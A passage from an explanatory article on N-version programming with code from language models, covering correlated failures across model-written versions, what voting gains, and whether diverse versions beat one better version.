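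The voting results also fit a simple explanation, that about 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three with at least two of these versions would then fail on all 419, and almost every other group would never fail. That predicts an average of 131 failures, which matches the result. These inputs would have a difficulty of 18/48, or about 0.38, which is below half, so larger groups would fail less often. The improvement would be slow, since a group of five would still fail on about 111 inputs per million. A vote of all 48 would never fail, because the 27 perfect versions would always be a majority.

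Programs are now cheap to generate, so a 48-way vote is less impractical than it would have been in 1986. But an easier way to get a program with no failures was to use a single version from Codex, because none of the Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests had any.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The models included Qwen3.5 397B, a hybrid, and both a dense and an MoE version of Gemma 4, but Ron and colleagues did not group the failures by architecture. They also generated only one program for each combination, so another run could produce a different set of failures.

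*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), a tool from the same research group, has a narrower purpose. It uses a language model to rewrite existing functions in different ways and a proof tool to check that each rewrite behaves identically to the original. It produced 234 such variants from 30 functions in the programming language C. The variants protect against bugs in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, because a compiler bug is unlikely to affect all of them. But because they behave identically to the original function, they also share any mistake in it.

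### Twelve models and 224 problems

One missile program may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for earlier models. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, wrote solutions in five languages. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

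In about 66% of the pairs of programs, the number of tests that both programs failed was significantly higher than expected by chance. The excess was larger for unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allows.

Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, and voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The researchers also calculated each gain as a share of what voting could have gained if the programs had failed independently.

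| Programs in the vote | All from the same model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. Asking one model for five "creative" solutions therefore gives little protection against that model's usual mistakes.

These percentages measure something different from the fold reductions given earlier. In the worked example with easy and hard inputs, a vote of three fails eight times as often as an independent vote would, yet it achieves 77% of the possible improvement. Both figures hold because an independent vote would have removed almost all the failures, and the actual vote still removed most of them.

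Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study, whereas Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models erred more alike on question sets. Manual inspection suggests this is partly because weak models shared simple errors that strong models avoided, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. The measure may also contribute. With ten tests, two programs that fail only the same single test score 3, but if one of them also fails four other tests, the score is 1. Pairing a strong model with a weak one can therefore make their failures look less alike than they are.

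Nogueira and colleagues write that the correlation holds regardless of architecture. Their models included both dense and MoE designs, but the study doesn't compare dense pairs with mixed pairs, so it can't show whether architecture made a difference. Their baseline also treats all the tests within a group as equally hard, so uneven difficulty may explain some of the excess.

### Diversity or one better system

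A team with the budget for three versions could instead spend it all on improving one. In the worked example, voting among three versions cuts failures 3.9-fold, so a single version is the better choice if tripling the effort on it would cut its failures by more than 3.9-fold. If the versions failed independently, that threshold would be 31-fold, so correlated failures make the case for diversity much weaker.

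Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, favored several versions, particularly when failures are costly. A programmer's blog post, *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha found nearly the opposite, that a project with limited time and money should almost always spend them on one reliable version.

Whether a second version is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly extra work improves a single program. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this improvement slows down because testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first. Later faults take more work to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In one set of IBM records, a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. A second version may therefore be worthwhile for a program that has already been tested a lot,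 but not for one that still has obvious faults.

In an earlier paper, also titled *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) stress that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average", which doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be. Testing can't guarantee this either when the required reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such levels no experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

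Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited communication between its software and system engineers. Those engineers catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other.

With language models, a buyer can often get a better single system just by choosing a stronger model. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97.

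A second model is more useful as a check, like the second program on the A310, than as part of a vote. In the worked example, two versions both fail on 0.10% of inputs, while a vote of three fails on 0.28%, so a system that stops whenever two versions disagree lets through fewer mistakes than the vote and needs one fewer version. However, the two versions disagree on about 2% of inputs, which a person or a backup system has to handle. Even though joint failures are 8.4 times as common as independence predicts, the second version exposes about 91% of the first one's mistakes.

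The choice of partner still matters a great deal. In the 1986 experiment, version 24 would have exposed all 323 failures of version 8, while version 20 might have exposed none of them. Both partners came from Irvine, were written in Pascal, and had passed their 200 acceptance tests. The difference between them appeared only when each was run on the same inputs as version 8.
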